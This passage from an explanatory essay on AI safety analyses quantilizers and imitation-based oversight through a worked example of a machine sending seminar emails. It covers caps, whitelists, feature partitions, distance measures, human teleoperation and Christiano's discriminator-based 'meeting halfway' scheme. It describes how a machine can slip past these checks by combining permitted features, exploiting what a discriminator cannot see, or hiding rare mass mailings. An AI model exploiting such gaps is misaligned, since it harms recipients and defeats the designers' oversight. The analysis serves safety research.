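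Setting a cap takes less knowledge than defining a class, because designers only have to believe that more or faster emails do at least as much harm as fewer or slower ones. If harm is proportional to the number of emails, a cap also limits L to the cap divided by the human average for the class. For the class "some email", a cap of 500 lowers L from 364 to about 18, and the limit on hidden cost from 80,000 to 4,000. The machine would still send 500 emails every time, so designers should also separate batches by exact number where they have enough data. This lowers the average number of emails sent to 140.

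A single careless person can greatly raise a cap based on the human maximum. If one campaign in a thousand had 5,000 emails, the cap would rise tenfold, but the 99th percentile would still be 500.

Caps don't restrict features that are missing from the list. An invitation with the subject line "Your account closes tonight" might fill more seats while staying within every cap. *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post on side effects, proposes the opposite default, called whitelisting, which allows a few effects and penalises all others. A quantilizer could follow this rule by putting every machine action with an unlisted effect in its own class. That would rule out the alarming subject line if the software could detect that it alarms people. It would also rule out an invitation that leads two colleagues to have lunch together, unless the whitelist included that effect.

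### Matching under several partitions

A partition that combines six features of ten values each has a million classes. Designers could instead use six separate partitions of ten classes each, and let the machine reach each of these 60 classes at most 1/q times as often as people do. They would need far fewer demonstrations to estimate 60 probabilities than to estimate a million.

The usual guarantee holds if the hidden cost is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature. The average of each part is then at most 1/q times its human average, so the same bound holds for the total. Suppose each email does one unit of harm, and writing to strangers adds a flat ten units per campaign. If people write to strangers in 2% of campaigns, their average harm is 22.2. With q = 0.1, the machine can write to strangers in at most 20% of campaigns, so its average harm is at most 142, within the limit of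 222.

The guarantee fails when features interact, because the machine can combine classes in ways that people never do. Suppose people send batches of 500 emails only to subscribers, and write to strangers only in batches of five. The partition by size and the partition by audience both permit 500 emails to strangers, because people do send batches of 500 and do write to strangers. If each email to a stranger does ten units of harm and each email to a subscriber does one, the human average is 22.9 and the limit should be 229. A machine that sends 500 emails to strangers 20% of the time and 50 to subscribers otherwise averages 1,040.

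Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by requiring all their variables to match at once, but the number of classes then grows exponentially with the number of variables. A compromise is to match every pair of features. Six features form 15 pairs with 100 classes each, or 1,500 classes. Matching pairs would rule out the 500 emails to strangers, but not a harmful combination of three features whose pairs all occur in the human record.

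### A distance instead of classes

Similarity can't define classes because it isn't transitive, but designers could use it directly. Krakovna and colleagues do this for environments so large that an agent may never reach a given situation exactly. They define the similarity of two situations at distance δ as e^(−δ). If the distance is zero between identical situations and infinite otherwise, their measure reduces to exact matching.

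A quantilizer could share out the probability of each human action h among the machine's actions in proportion to their similarity to h:

B(a) = Σ D(h) · s(a, h)/S(h)

Here s(a, h) is the similarity of a and h, S(h) is the total similarity of all machine actions to h, and the sum runs over all human actions. The machine then draws from the top fraction q of B. This removes the sharp boundaries between classes, so the result no longer changes abruptly if people send 1,000 emails instead of 999.

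The result depends heavily on how designers measure distance. If similarity halves with every seven emails of difference, a machine with q = 0.1 sends about 150 emails on average. If similarity instead halves whenever one batch is twice the size of the other, it sends about 6,600. Both measures sound reasonable. The second may even seem more natural, since most people would say 500 and 510 emails are more alike than 5 and 15.

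Designers can guarantee a limit on the expected hidden cost if they know how quickly the hidden cost can change. Suppose it changes by at most c per unit of distance, and the average distance between a human action and the machine action that replaces it is d. The expected hidden cost is then at most (human average + c·d)/q. With the seven-email measure, c is 1 per email and d is about 9 emails, so the limit is about 310. This scheme lets the machine take any action, however different from what people do, so the limit depends entirely on c being correct.

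Combining several features in one distance also requires weights. Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues measure the distance between two robot arms by adding weighted differences in position and direction. Designers of the seminar machine would likewise have to decide how many extra emails count as much as one stranger among the recipients. A graded distance therefore requires some of the knowledge that designers can do without when they use a simple list of features.

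### People at the machine's controls

Designers can avoid much of the matching problem by having people demonstrate the task with the machine's own tools. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that a person could operate the AI by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the AI's. Ebner von Eschenbach and colleagues note that many robotics researchers avoid the correspondence problem in a similar way, by steering the robot remotely or guiding its arm by hand.

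If the department's staff publicise seminars through the mail program's interface, the machine can take the same actions as they do. The matched share then rises to 1, and Taylor's original theorem applies without outcome classes.

But better tools may also change what people do. Suppose 1% of staff, who used to send five emails by hand, now send 10,000 because it takes only one command. The human average rises from 22 to 122. With q = 0.1, the machine sends 10,000 emails in 10% of campaigns and averages 1,135, up from 140. The guarantee still holds, but only because people now do much more harm on average, which raises the limit from 220 to about 1,220.

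Unlike the old record, the new one also shows whether people refrain from mass mailing when it is easy. If none of 1,000 campaigns with the new tools includes a mass mailing, designers can be 95% confident that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would send one in at most 3% of campaigns. If some people do send mass mailings, designers can delete those campaigns from the record. They must recognise the harm first, which is easier after somebody has complained than in advance.

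When a task is very hard to do through a machine's controls, Christiano suggests having another AI help the person. It might handle a robot's basic movements while the person decides what the robot should do. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a player who controls a game character with instructions such as "move to point X". Such tools can reintroduce coarse classes. If the staff have a button labelled "invite everyone who might be interested", software determines how many people are invited, and the human record contains only a click.

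### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes letting the human demonstrator, Hugh, and the machine, Arthur, adapt to each other. Hugh always completes the task while trying to look like Arthur, and Arthur tries to look like Hugh. A second AI, Eva, tries to tell their work apart. Her judgements divide all the ways of doing the task into those she attributes to Hugh and those she attributes to Arthur, so nobody has to write a list of features.

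In the seminar example, Eva might first recognise Hugh by the uneven pauses between his emails. Hugh could then start sending them through the programming interface. If Arthur sends 10,000 emails, Eva can recognise him because Hugh would never send that many, so Arthur has a reason to stop. They might both end up sending small batches through the interface.

Only Hugh tries to fill seats, while Arthur and Eva are rewarded solely for how well they do in the guessing game. Christiano argues that this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva can also treat an action's catastrophic consequences as evidence that it came from Arthur, and designers can reject any action she attributes to him.

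The method works only if Hugh and Arthur can both complete the task in some way that leaves Eva unable to tell them apart. Hugh also has to understand what gives him away, so Eva must give detailed feedback, explain her judgements or use a model that people can inspect. Christiano acknowledges that the procedure takes a lot of work. To reduce it, he suggests that Arthur normally act alone and pause occasionally. During a pause, Hugh produces his own action without seeing Arthur's choice, and Eva compares the two.

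Eva's judgements depend on what she can detect, which may have little to do with harm. If she sees the text and number of emails but not their timing, Arthur can send them all in one second. If she sees the message headers, Hugh may have to change his mail program to remove a harmless difference.

Arthur can also easily overlook rare harms. Suppose he sends 10,000 emails in 1% of campaigns and otherwise behaves exactly like Hugh. Eva sees one campaign from each and guesses which is Arthur's, and she is right 50.5% of the time. She gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a mistake, and Arthur scores the opposite, so the mass mailings lower his score by only 0.01 points per round on average. A perfect player would still stop sending them, but a learning program might not detect such a small loss. The mass mailings add 100 emails to the average campaign, more than four times the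 average for a human campaign. If designers then used Arthur's behaviour as the base distribution for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, it could send 10,000 emails in one campaign out of ten.
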